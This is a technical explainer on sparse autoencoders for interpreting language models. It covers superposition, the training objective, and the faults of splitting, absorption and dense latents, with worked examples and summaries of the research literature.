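# Design principles for successors to sparse autoencoders

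## What a sparse autoencoder does and how its concepts go wrong

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to break down the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. The language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. People can't read an activation directly, so the autoencoder rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few parts from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each part stands for one thing a person would recognise, such as French text or a mention of a dog. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. It works well enough that laboratories have applied it to their largest models, but it also goes wrong in similar ways across models.

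### Concepts as directions

Neurons, the single entries of the activation, are the obvious parts to inspect but make poor units because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Directions are a better candidate. In early work on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, researchers found that taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. The linear representation hypothesis, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes it, is that an activation is the sum $a_1w_1 + a_2w_2 + \dots$ over all the concepts present, where concept $i$ has direction $w_i$ and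 is present with strength $a_i$. A concept may be a very complicated function of the text; only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. Most of what follows depends on this hypothesis.

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when concepts outnumber neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out one neuron per concept. Superposition is the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. The overlap causes interference, because a reading along one direction includes a little of every other concept present whose direction is similar. Rare concepts seldom occur together, so they interfere little. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five concepts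 into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important concepts when concepts were present most of the time, but stored more of them, along overlapping directions, when they were rare.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. Three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one concept is present, with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and recovers the concept exactly. If all three concepts are equally present, they cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this case from one where no concept is present.

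Superposition certainly happens in toy networks, but it is less clear how far the same picture holds in large models. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know what would generalise.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

If activations are sums of a few directions from an unknown list, then finding the list is an old mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues chose the sparse autoencoder over stronger algorithms for this problem, partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find concepts that the language model itself can't access.

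Let $x$ be an activation of length $n$, and let the autoencoder have $m$ latents, its basic units, with $m$ larger than $n$. The encoder gives each latent a strength:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, each weighted by its strength:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

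Here $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is the direction of latent $i$. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and $m$ is its width. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets $b$ to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks.

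Suppose an activation has two entries, $x = (2.6,\ 0.8)$, and the autoencoder has three latents with directions $d_1 = (1,\ 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction, which gives 2.6, 2.2 and $-0.92$. It then adds offsets of $-0.6$, $-1.2$ and $0$ to get 2.0, 1.0 and $-0.92$, and the ReLU sets the last value to zero. The decoder uses the two active latents to compute $2 \times (1,\ 0) + 1 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (2.6,\ 0.8)$, which equals $x$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the loss is $0 + 0.3 \times (2 + 1) = 0.9$.

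The early papers set the pattern for later work. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Anthropic and OpenAI moved on to their own commercial models within about a year, according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes training 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. The rebuilt activations still left a lot out. When the team put them back into GPT-4, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget.

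### Ways to keep most latents silent

Researchers want to limit L0, the number of latents active on an input. But L0 changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training, and the first sparse autoencoders used the L1 penalty instead. This penalty causes shrinkage, which means that training settles on strengths that are too small even when it has found the right latents. In the example above, lowering both strengths by 0.1 changes the rebuilt activation to (2.44, 0.72). This adds 0.032 to the squared error but takes 0.06 off the penalty, so the loss falls from 0.9 to 0.872. Three later designs avoid shrinkage.

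TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the main loss needs no penalty. Simple and complicated inputs therefore get the same number of latents.

BatchTopK spreads the same budget over a batch of inputs by keeping the $B \times k$ largest strengths across all $B$ inputs. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. After training, they replaced the batch rule with a fixed threshold.

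JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. It sets the latent's strength to zero below that threshold and leaves it unchanged above. Training penalises L0 directly, using an approximate gradient to handle the jump at the threshold, but reaching a chosen L0 takes repeated trial runs.

Transcoders and crosscoders are variants of the sparse autoencoder that keep the sparse latents but change what the decoder reconstructs. A transcoder reads the input of one of the model's sublayers and predicts that sublayer's output, so its latents represent a step of computation. Researchers can then read part of one latent's influence on a later latent from the weights, as Shi and colleagues explain, though only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the sublayer well. A crosscoder reads from and writes to several layers at once, so researchers don't have to find the same persistent concept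 again at every layer.

These losses reward accurate rebuilding with few active latents, and none of them contains a term for concepts. Gao and colleagues noted that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input would rebuild everything perfectly without explaining anything.

### Three ways a latent misleads its user

People mostly use a latent to detect a concept or to steer the model. To detect a concept, they treat a positive latent strength $f_i$ as a sign that the concept is present. To steer, they raise $f_i$ or set it to zero, then run the rest of the model on the altered activation. Both uses assume that the latent matches the concept.

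In splitting, several narrow latents replace one broad latent as the dictionary widens. The classic example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 latent in a dictionary of 512 latents and three in a dictionary of 4,096. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters in base64 strings and another on digits. The third looked arbitrary until they noticed that the strings it fired on decoded to readable text. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more for base64.

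A user who mistakes the letters latent for a detector of all base64 will miss much of it, and one who sets that latent to zero leaves the other base64 latents active. Splitting is still the mildest of the three faults, because the pieces are often easy to recognise and a user who finds them all can recombine them. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for capital and lower-case "L" and said that either level of detail might suit, depending on the purpose. Splitting is a worse problem when the model acts on the general concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

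Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent fails to fire on inputs where a more specific latent fires, and the specific latent includes the general direction instead. Chanin and colleagues discovered this while testing whether latents track the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Latent 6510 looked like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on the word "short". F1 counts both false alarms and misses, and a perfect detector scores 1.

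Another latent did, number 1085, which fires on "short" and its variants. The researchers had found a "starts with S" direction using a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. The cosine between that direction and latent 1085's was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but not if the researchers had first removed the latent's "starts with S" component. The model was therefore using "starts with S" information that had moved into the "short" latent.

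Absorption makes a detector miss cases, and the usual inspection won't reveal this, because people label a latent by looking at the inputs where it fires most strongly, and those all look right. A latent for deception could miss the cases where a more specific latent had taken over. Absorption also interferes with steering. Setting the "starts with S" latent to zero does nothing on "short", while raising the "short" latent also promotes "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested, though Shi and colleagues caution that the measured rates cover a single spelling task and depend on thresholds set by hand. Absorption happens roughly because training for sparsity favors one active latent over two.

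Dense latents are active on a large share of all tokens, roughly 10 to 50 per cent. If a latent fires on a third of tokens and a user wants it to detect a concept present on one token in a thousand, at most three in a thousand of its firings are correct, even if it never misses the concept. The latent is also hard to label, because examples from a third of all text have little obvious in common.

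Some dense latents do carry information, but their meaning seems to change from one document to another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied a pair in Gemma 2 2B with nearly opposite directions. In one document the two seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered the model along each direction and asked a second language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The answer was "unclear" about 4 per cent of the time when the examples came from the same document, and 71 per cent when they came from other documents. Somebody who learned what such a latent does from one text and then used it to steer another would mostly get something unrecognisable. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that these latents stand for one very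 abstract concept that nobody has managed to name, but that would not help the user.

### Four views of what to do

Researchers disagree about which part of the method is at fault. Some keep single directions as the unit and change the training loss so that it no longer favours split or absorbed latents. For example, *C2R* (2026) attributes both faults to sparsity rules that treat each input separately, and adds a term that compares latents across the inputs in a batch.

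Others would build the dictionary from blocks, small groups of directions that switch on and off together, instead of single directions. Shi and colleagues review evidence that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. A dictionary of single directions may cover such a shape with many small pieces.

A third position is to scale the existing method, with wider dictionaries and a better-chosen L0. It comes from a conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that an ideal set of fine-grained concepts exists and that a wide enough dictionary would reach it. If they are right, splitting is largely progress towards that set.

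The most radical proposal is to give up dictionaries of activations. Some supporters would instead train probes for the concepts they care about, and others would decompose the model's weights. They can cite comparisons, collected by Shi and colleagues, in which latents did worse than plain probes at detection and worse than ordinary prompting at steering.

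## Why the training objective rewards splitting and absorption

Splitting and absorption both lower the training loss. This happens even with just two concepts, a parent and a child, where the child occurs only when the parent does, as "labrador" occurs only with "dog". This case can be worked out by hand.

### A parent, a child and two latents

Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have directions $p$ and $c$, which are perpendicular unit vectors. Every labrador is a dog, so only three activations occur: $0$ when there is no dog, $p$ for a dog of another breed, and $p + c$ for a labrador. The autoencoder has two latents.

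The obvious dictionary gives each concept its own latent. On a labrador, the latents for $p$ and $c$ both fire with strength 1, so the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. Another dictionary keeps the dog direction $p$ but replaces $c$ with the joint direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length 1. The joint latent reconstructs $p + c$ exactly by firing with strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, with the dog latent inactive. This reduces the penalty from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$ and the number of active latents from 2 to 1.

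For this to work, the encoder has to silence the dog latent on labradors. These weights do so, with no offsets:

| Input | Dog latent (weights $p - c$) | Joint latent (weights $\sqrt{2}\,c$) | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 1 | 0 | $p$ |
| $p + c$ | 0 | 1.41 | $p + c$ |

This is absorption, with labradors as the gap in the dog latent.

Since both dictionaries rebuild every input perfectly, any penalty above zero favours the joint one. If 10 per cent of tokens mention a dog, including the 1 per cent that mention a labrador, the average penalty is $0.09 + 0.01 \times 2 = 0.11$ with separate latents and about 0.104 with the joint latent. This small reduction doesn't require $p$ and $c$ to be at right angles, because the straight line to $p + c$ is shorter than the route along $p$ and then along $c$ unless the two directions coincide.

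However, two latents can make this saving only in a hierarchy, where the child never appears without its parent. If $c$ could occur alone, the autoencoder would have to rebuild it by subtracting $p$ from $\sqrt{2}$ times the joint direction, which it can't do because strengths can't be negative.

Splitting reduces the number of active latents in the same way as absorption, but does so for every child feature. If each breed has its own latent that includes the dog direction, one active latent is enough to represent any dog, and the general dog latent is no longer needed.

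The joint dictionary, with one direction on the parent and one on the joint direction, is optimal for two such concepts. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites a proof of this from a research agenda by Lionel Levine.

### A proof with a dial

Chanin and colleagues proved that the loss falls steadily on the way from separate latents to full absorption. They used a number $\delta$ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete) for the degree of absorption. In the notation above, the encoder weights are $p - \delta c$ and $c$, and the decoder directions are $p$ and $c + \delta p$. On a labrador the two strengths are $1 - \delta$ and $1$, and the decoder computes

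$$(1 - \delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c,$$

so the rebuilt activation is exact for every $\delta$. If a share $P_{pc}$ of inputs contains both concepts and a share $P_p$ contains the parent alone, the average L1 penalty is

$$P_{pc}\,(2 - \delta) + P_p.$$

The penalty falls at the constant rate $P_{pc}$ as $\delta$ rises and is lowest at $\delta = 1$, so gradient descent meets no barrier along this path. An L0 penalty instead drops all at once when $\delta$ reaches 1, because two latents stay active on a labrador until then.

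The proof overstates how much absorption reduces the L1 penalty because it lets the decoder direction $c + \delta p$ grow longer than 1 as $\delta$ rises. An autoencoder can always reduce this penalty by lengthening directions and shrinking strengths. The proof therefore gives a penalty of 1 for full absorption, while the worked example gives 1.41. With the length held at 1, the penalty on a labrador is $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, so absorption still lowers it.

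A more serious limit, which Chanin and colleagues state themselves, is that the proof covers only a single one-parameter family of solutions. It shows that absorption beats separate latents within that family, but it does not rule out a third arrangement that is better than both, or show that training will find the family. The proof also assumes that concepts are perpendicular and always have strength 1, and that the child concept never occurs without its parent.

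In their toy experiments, which relax some of these assumptions, they placed four perpendicular concepts in a 50-dimensional space and trained an autoencoder with four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one concept became the child of another, with its overall frequency unchanged, absorption appeared in the latents for that pair but not in the other two.

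Absorption became partial when the parent's strength varied a little from input to input. The parent's latent fired at 0.22 when parent and child were both at strength 1, but did not fire when the parent was at 0.75. A joint latent can't adjust the parent and the child separately, so the parent's latent fires weakly as a correction. A milder version of the pattern appeared even when 5 per cent of the child's occurrences came without the parent, so absorption is clearest in a strict hierarchy but does not require one.

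### Counting absorption in a language model

Real models have no list of true concepts to check against, so Chanin and colleagues used a spelling task, where the right answer is always known. Each prompt gave a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. The researchers trained a probe for each letter on the activations at the new word and compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2.

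No autoencoder's latents matched the probes. At low L0 the letter latents gave few false alarms but missed many words, and at high L0 it was the other way round. A miss by itself doesn't prove absorption, because a latent may simply be a poor detector. The absorption score therefore counts only the misses for which another latent has taken over the letter:

1. Find the latents that together stand for the letter. Start with the best one and add another if it raises the F1 score of a small classifier by more than 0.03. This step allows for ordinary splitting.
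2. Collect the words on which all of these latents are silent although the probe detects the letter.
3. For each such word, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would drop if each active latent went to zero.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's direction, and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

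The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. It rose as dictionaries got wider and as L0 got lower. Both trends fit the theory, since a wider dictionary has a larger number of specific latents that can absorb a general one, and stronger pressure for sparsity increases the benefit of absorption.

The measured absorption rate is probably too low. The metric counts a case only when the letter latents are completely inactive, so it would miss the partial absorption seen in the toy experiment. It also misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The metric does not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter information to the end of the prompt, and changing the activation at the word itself has little effect.

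### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, starts from the other end. Instead of comparing chosen solutions, he derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet, whatever the data. He leaves out the encoder and lets the strengths on each input take whatever values minimise the loss:

$$\min_{d,\,f,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert x - b - \textstyle\sum_i f_i d_i \big\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i f_i\Big], \qquad f_i \ge 0,\quad \lVert d_i \rVert_2 = 1.$$

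Separate dog and labrador latents are not at an optimum of this loss, because a small change can lower it. Suppose we lower the dog latent's strength by a tiny fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labrador latent's strength, and add $\varepsilon$ times the dog direction to the labrador direction. The rebuilt activation stays the same. Let $m$ be the labrador latent's average strength over all inputs and $\theta$ the angle between the two directions. The dog latent's penalty falls by $\varepsilon m$. The labrador direction becomes slightly longer, and scaling it back to length 1 adds $\varepsilon m \cos\theta$ to the labrador latent's penalty. The net saving is $\varepsilon m (1 - \cos\theta)$, which is positive unless the two directions are the same.

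Only an input on which the labrador latent fires without the dog latent can stand in the way. The change would push the dog latent below zero there, which the constraint forbids. To avoid that, one has to raise the dog latent on every input by $\varepsilon M$, where $M$ is the labrador latent's greatest strength while the dog latent is silent. (The offset $b$ cancels the effect on the rebuilt activation, but the penalty remains.) The pair is therefore stable against this change only if

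$$1 - \cos\theta \le \frac{M}{m}.$$

If the labrador latent fires only when the dog latent does, $M$ is zero and the inequality fails for any two distinct directions. So at an optimum, no latent fires only when another does.

Dorrell's full condition treats all latents together, using the convex hull of a set of points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For latent $i$, take every input on which it is silent and record the strengths of all the latents, each divided by its own average. Then

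$$1 - \cos\theta_i \in \mathrm{Conv}\left\{\frac{f(x)}{\bar f} \;:\; f_i(x) = 0\right\},$$

where $\cos\theta_i$ is the list of cosines between $d_i$ and every direction in the dictionary, and the subtraction and division go entry by entry. In words, the angles between a latent's direction and the others must fit what the other latents do while it is silent. Besides nested latents, this excludes latents with very similar directions that are never silent together.

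Splitting passes the test because a latent for labradors and a latent for poodles each fire at full strength while the other is inactive. Absorption passes for the same reason, since it turns the dog latent into a latent for dogs that are not labradors. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one category means "none of the others". A remedy could therefore lower the absorption score by splitting "dog" completely into breeds, without recovering the general concept.

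Concepts with independent ranges are one of two kinds that survive easily. Ranges are independent when switching one concept off still lets the others take any strength they could otherwise take. "French text" and "mentions a dog" are a plausible pair. Such concepts can be correlated, as long as each sometimes reaches full strength without the other.

The other is a set of exclusive categories, such as mammal, fish and bird. If category $j$ occurs on a share $q_j$ of inputs and some inputs belong to no category, the latents meet the condition exactly when, for every $k$,

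$$\sum_{j \ne k} q_j\,(1 - \cos\theta_{kj}) \le 1.$$

Perpendicular directions always satisfy this condition. With four categories that each appear on 20 per cent of inputs, the sum is 0.6. If the other three directions pointed exactly opposite to the first, the sum would be 1.2 and the arrangement would be unstable. If at least half of inputs contain none of the categories, every arrangement of directions is stable.

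A related condition governs what a dictionary can leave out. Suppose the rebuilt activation lacks a concept with direction $u$, and let $s(x)$ be that concept's strength minus its average, with variance $\sigma^2$. Then every latent $i$ must satisfy

$$-\,d_i \cdot u \in \frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Conv}\{s(x) : f_i(x) = 0\}.$$

For a single missing concept, the convex hull is the range from its smallest to its largest value. A dictionary can leave out "French text" if that concept varies widely while each latent is inactive. It can't keep a dog latent and leave out a perpendicular "labrador" direction, because labradors are always absent when the dog latent is inactive, so the range shrinks to one negative number. The optimum instead mixes some of the labrador direction into the dog latent. A larger $\lambda$ widens the range, so a stronger penalty allows the dictionary to leave out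 more concepts.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell derived them for ideal dictionary learning, not for a particular encoder. He uses the same approach to explain dense latents and the endless splitting of features in very wide dictionaries.

### The test on GPT-2 small

Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on a public autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. He ran it on about 65,000 tokens from its training dataset of web pages and kept the roughly 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5 per cent of those tokens. He found no violations among the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents, or among the 77 million pairs he got by lowering the cut-off to 0.2 per cent.

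Violations did appear when he moved the autoencoder away from its training data. When he applied it unchanged to layers 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 of the model, it produced 146, 22, 0, 0 and 3 violating pairs, respectively. English Wikipedia produced none, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code produced some. In one French case, a latent for foreign words in English text fired so widely that a latent for words such as "as" and "like" never fired without it. The residual condition held on the training data and on Wikipedia in all three languages, but failed on code.

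The clean result on the training data is weaker evidence than 14 million pairs suggest, because a single exception can be enough for a pair to pass. A dictionary full of loose hierarchies would therefore pass as easily as an optimal one. Suppose a child latent fires on 400 of the 65,000 tokens, always equally strongly, and only once without its parent. Then $M/m$ is about 160, and $1 - \cos\theta$ can't exceed 2, so the pair passes.

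The violations elsewhere show that the condition can fail, but many have a simple cause. In layer 6, 18 of the 22 pairs share one parent latent. It fires on all of the first 40 tokens of a text, so any latent that fires only on those tokens counts as its child. In layer 8, it fires on only 6 to 38 per cent of those tokens. Dorrell suggests using the conditions as a low-compute check on whether an autoencoder suits new data. The experiment supports that use better than the claim that trained autoencoders are at an optimum.

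### Whether training reaches the optimum

Plascencia's experiments show that we can't assume trained autoencoders will match the theory. He built data from 256 known concepts in 64 dimensions, made some or all of them parent-child pairs, and trained 200 standard L1 autoencoders, then 3,300 more with the usual small-batch training. None of them recovered all the concepts, and none contained a latent on the joint direction of two concepts, although the theory predicts such a latent for a single pair.

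The autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but most of their latents matched none of the concepts. In the 200 main runs, the share of latents active on an input was 10 to 28 times the share of concepts present. Plascencia does not settle the cause, which could be the simple encoder, the number of concepts, the finite data or the course of training. His criterion for a joint latent is also strict, so it would miss milder mixing. Chanin and colleagues did get absorption from training, but with only four concepts, which had plenty of room. The proofs show that the training objective favours absorption, but the spelling experiment remains the better evidence that absorption occurs in language-model autoencoders.

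Something other than the sparsity penalty may also encourage splitting and absorption. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analysed a loss that contains only the reconstruction error and leaves sparsity to the activation function, as TopK does. They proved that when concepts form a hierarchy, an encoder can produce patterns in which, for example, one latent responds only to border collies and another to the remaining dog breeds. They link such patterns to partial minima, where the loss can't be lowered by changing only the encoder or only the decoder.

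Training can get stuck at a partial minimum even though a better solution exists. If this happens often, a new penalty won't be enough, and the training procedure will need to change too. But we can't tell how often it happens just from the existence of partial minima. The analysis also approximates the loss by treating concepts one at a time, so it omits the overlap $p + c$ behind the worked example.

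### When children merge into their parent

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for when absorption begins, but it uses "absorption" to mean that several child features merge into a shared parent direction and lose their separate latents. Chanin and colleagues use the word for cases where the child's latent survives and the parent's latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should.

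Their model has a parent direction $v$, say for fruit, and children $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, such as apple and banana. The directions $v$ and $r_i$ are perpendicular and of length 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much distinguishes the children. When $k$ children are present, the activation is their sum, $kv + \alpha \sum r_i$. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent. A latent for each child gives no error and costs $\lambda k$. One parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but loses the distinguishing parts, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper once

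$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 when two children are present at once and about 0.31 when five are. There is no threshold when only one child is present, because a single child latent reconstructs the input exactly.

Merging children discards information, so it lowers the training loss only when the sparsity penalty is strong enough, and a small enough $\lambda$ prevents it. Absorption discards no information and lowers the loss at every $\lambda$ above zero, so reducing $\lambda$ weakens the incentive to absorb but doesn't remove it.

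The formula compares only two pure strategies. In simulations it predicted the switch to within about 5 per cent in all 30 settings, but those simulations compared only the same two strategies. Trained TopK autoencoders switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, where each family had 16 children, they kept both the parent direction and parts that distinguished the children.

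The evidence from a real model is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues committed in advance to a measure on Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and expected a correlation of $-0.6$ or lower. They got $+0.41$, which they traced to family size. A new measure, which compares how well decoder directions match parents and children, gave $-0.61$ and $-0.91$ at two layers on held-out word families. Using held-out families makes it less likely that the new measure was merely fitted to the data, but it was tested on only one model and one set of autoencoders.

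### The charge that has to go

None of the standard ways to enforce sparsity removes the reward for absorption. On a labrador, the L1 penalty is 2 for separate latents and 1.41 for the joint latent. Lowering $\lambda$ shrinks both penalties in proportion, so the joint latent's remains lower. Penalizing the number of active latents instead widens the gap to 2 against 1. Under TopK, using the joint latent lets the autoencoder use another latent to represent something else.

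A new objective must not add an extra penalty when a parent fires alongside its child. One option is to penalize the pair by its combined length, $\sqrt{f_p^2 + f_c^2}$. The penalty for separate latents is then also 1.41, so the objective no longer rewards absorption, but it doesn't favor separate latents either. Another option is to drop the parent's penalty whenever the child fires. The penalty for separate latents is then 1, so the objective favors them, provided that the training procedure can identify which latent is the parent.

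The objective still needs a sparsity penalty because, as Tang and colleagues show, a dictionary can reach zero reconstruction error without containing a single true concept. The penalty must still apply to unrelated latents that fire together, and exempt only those in the same hierarchy.

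## Why some latents stay dense and wider dictionaries keep splitting

Concept hierarchies explain absorption, but two other faults would remain without them. Some latents fire on a large share of tokens, although training pushes every latent to fire rarely. And as a dictionary widens, the L1 penalty favors splitting unrelated concepts.

### Dense latents in Gemma 2

Sun and colleagues count a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens. In the Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, about a hundred of the 16,384 latents are dense by this standard.

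To test whether dense latents come from training or from the activations themselves, the researchers took a TopK autoencoder for layer 25 and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from every activation. A new autoencoder trained on the remainder had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder still had many dense latents. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents settled within about 100,000 steps, and longer training did not change it.

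The density therefore comes from the activations, but each dense latent doesn't necessarily stand for one dense concept. The test would have given the same result if many rare concepts shared the deleted subspace and the autoencoder had combined them, and Sun and colleagues accept that some dense latents may be noisy mixtures of this kind. The test also covers only layer 25, where dense latents are unusually common. Their share is steady from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers.

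Some dense latents have identifiable functions, which is better evidence that they carry information. In early layers, several track a token's distance from the start of its sentence or paragraph. A model needs this information on every token (a full stop is more likely after twenty words than after two), so there is no reason to expect these latents to fire rarely. Artificial line breaks that the researchers inserted did not affect the paragraph latents, so they seem to track real paragraphs.

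At layer 25, 40 per cent of the dense latents have a sizeable component in directions that barely affect the scores of possible next tokens. One pair rises and falls with the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, but much less when the researchers froze the step that rescales each activation to a standard length. This suggests that extra length in that direction makes everything else shrink in the rescaling, which flattens the prediction. Other latents in the same group had almost no effect on entropy.

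Another fifth of the dense latents at layer 25 raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. In early layers, some dense latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in". One pair follows the direction along which activations vary most, and nobody has found a meaning for it. Together with the pairs whose meaning changes from document to document, these classes cover less than half of the dense latents. The paper's claim that dense latents are features, not bugs, is well supported for those latents but remains open for the rest.

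### Opposite pairs

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues scored pairs of latents by multiplying the cosine between their encoder weights by the cosine between their decoder directions. Opposite latents have both cosines near $-1$, so they score near 1. Identical latents would also score near 1, but there were none. Most latents that fire on more than 30 per cent of tokens had a partner with which they scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and in both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

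*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, adds that the two members of a pair never fire together. It also found that training from a different random start gives the same dense subspace but different latents within it. The subspace is therefore a property of the model, but the autoencoder's choice of axes within it is partly arbitrary. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because dense latents fire together so often that sparsity gives little reason to prefer one set of axes over another. A label for a single dense latent may then describe nothing that the model uses, which is one argument for treating the subspace as a block.

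### Why a dense variable gets two latents

Dorrell shows that the L1 penalty alone produces opposite pairs in a simple case that can be solved completely. Each activation is a single number, so a latent can only point up or down. If $\lambda$ is very small, the autoencoder reconstructs every input almost exactly, and the penalty on an input is its distance from the decoder's offset $b$. The best offset therefore minimizes the total distance to the data.

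Suppose a rare variable has the values 0, 0, 0, 2 and 4 on five tokens. With the offset at 0, one upward latent has these values as its strengths, which add up to 6. Raising the offset by a small amount $\delta$ would move it closer to two of the values and farther from the other three, so the total strength would rise by $\delta$. Reconstructing the three zeros would also require a second, downward latent, so one latent with the offset at 0 is best.

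Now let the variable be a token's position in a five-word sentence, with the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. With the offset at 0, one latent has a total strength of 10. Raising the offset by $\delta$ brings four inputs closer and leaves only one farther away, so the total falls by $3\delta$. The total keeps falling until the offset reaches the median, 2, where as many inputs lie above as below:

| Position | One latent, offset 0 | Downward latent, offset 2 | Upward latent, offset 2 |
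|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 3 |

One of the two opposite latents means "early in the sentence" and the other means "late". They never fire together, and they have a total of 6 instead of 10.

In general, a variable that takes its lowest value on more than half of the inputs gets one latent, and a denser variable gets two. With two latents, the offset is the median, so neither latent can fire on more than half of the inputs. Dorrell points out that the dense latents in Gemma stay within this limit.

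A distant cluster of very high values doesn't justify a third latent, because that latent would have to point the same way as one of the first two and would save nothing. When he fitted ten latents to data of this kind, only two ever fired.

Dorrell's argument uses the L1 penalty, so it does not directly cover the latents that Sun and colleagues studied. Gemma Scope instead penalises the number of active latents, and the same pairs appear under TopK, which has no penalty. A central offset probably helps there too, because if most values of a variable lie near the middle, an offset in the middle leaves more inputs close enough to need no latent. But nobody has worked this case out as rigorously.

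### Letting strengths be negative

If opposite pairs exist because strengths can't be negative, the obvious remedy is to allow negative strengths. A single latent could then represent position in the sentence with strengths $-2$, $-1$, 0, 1 and 2.

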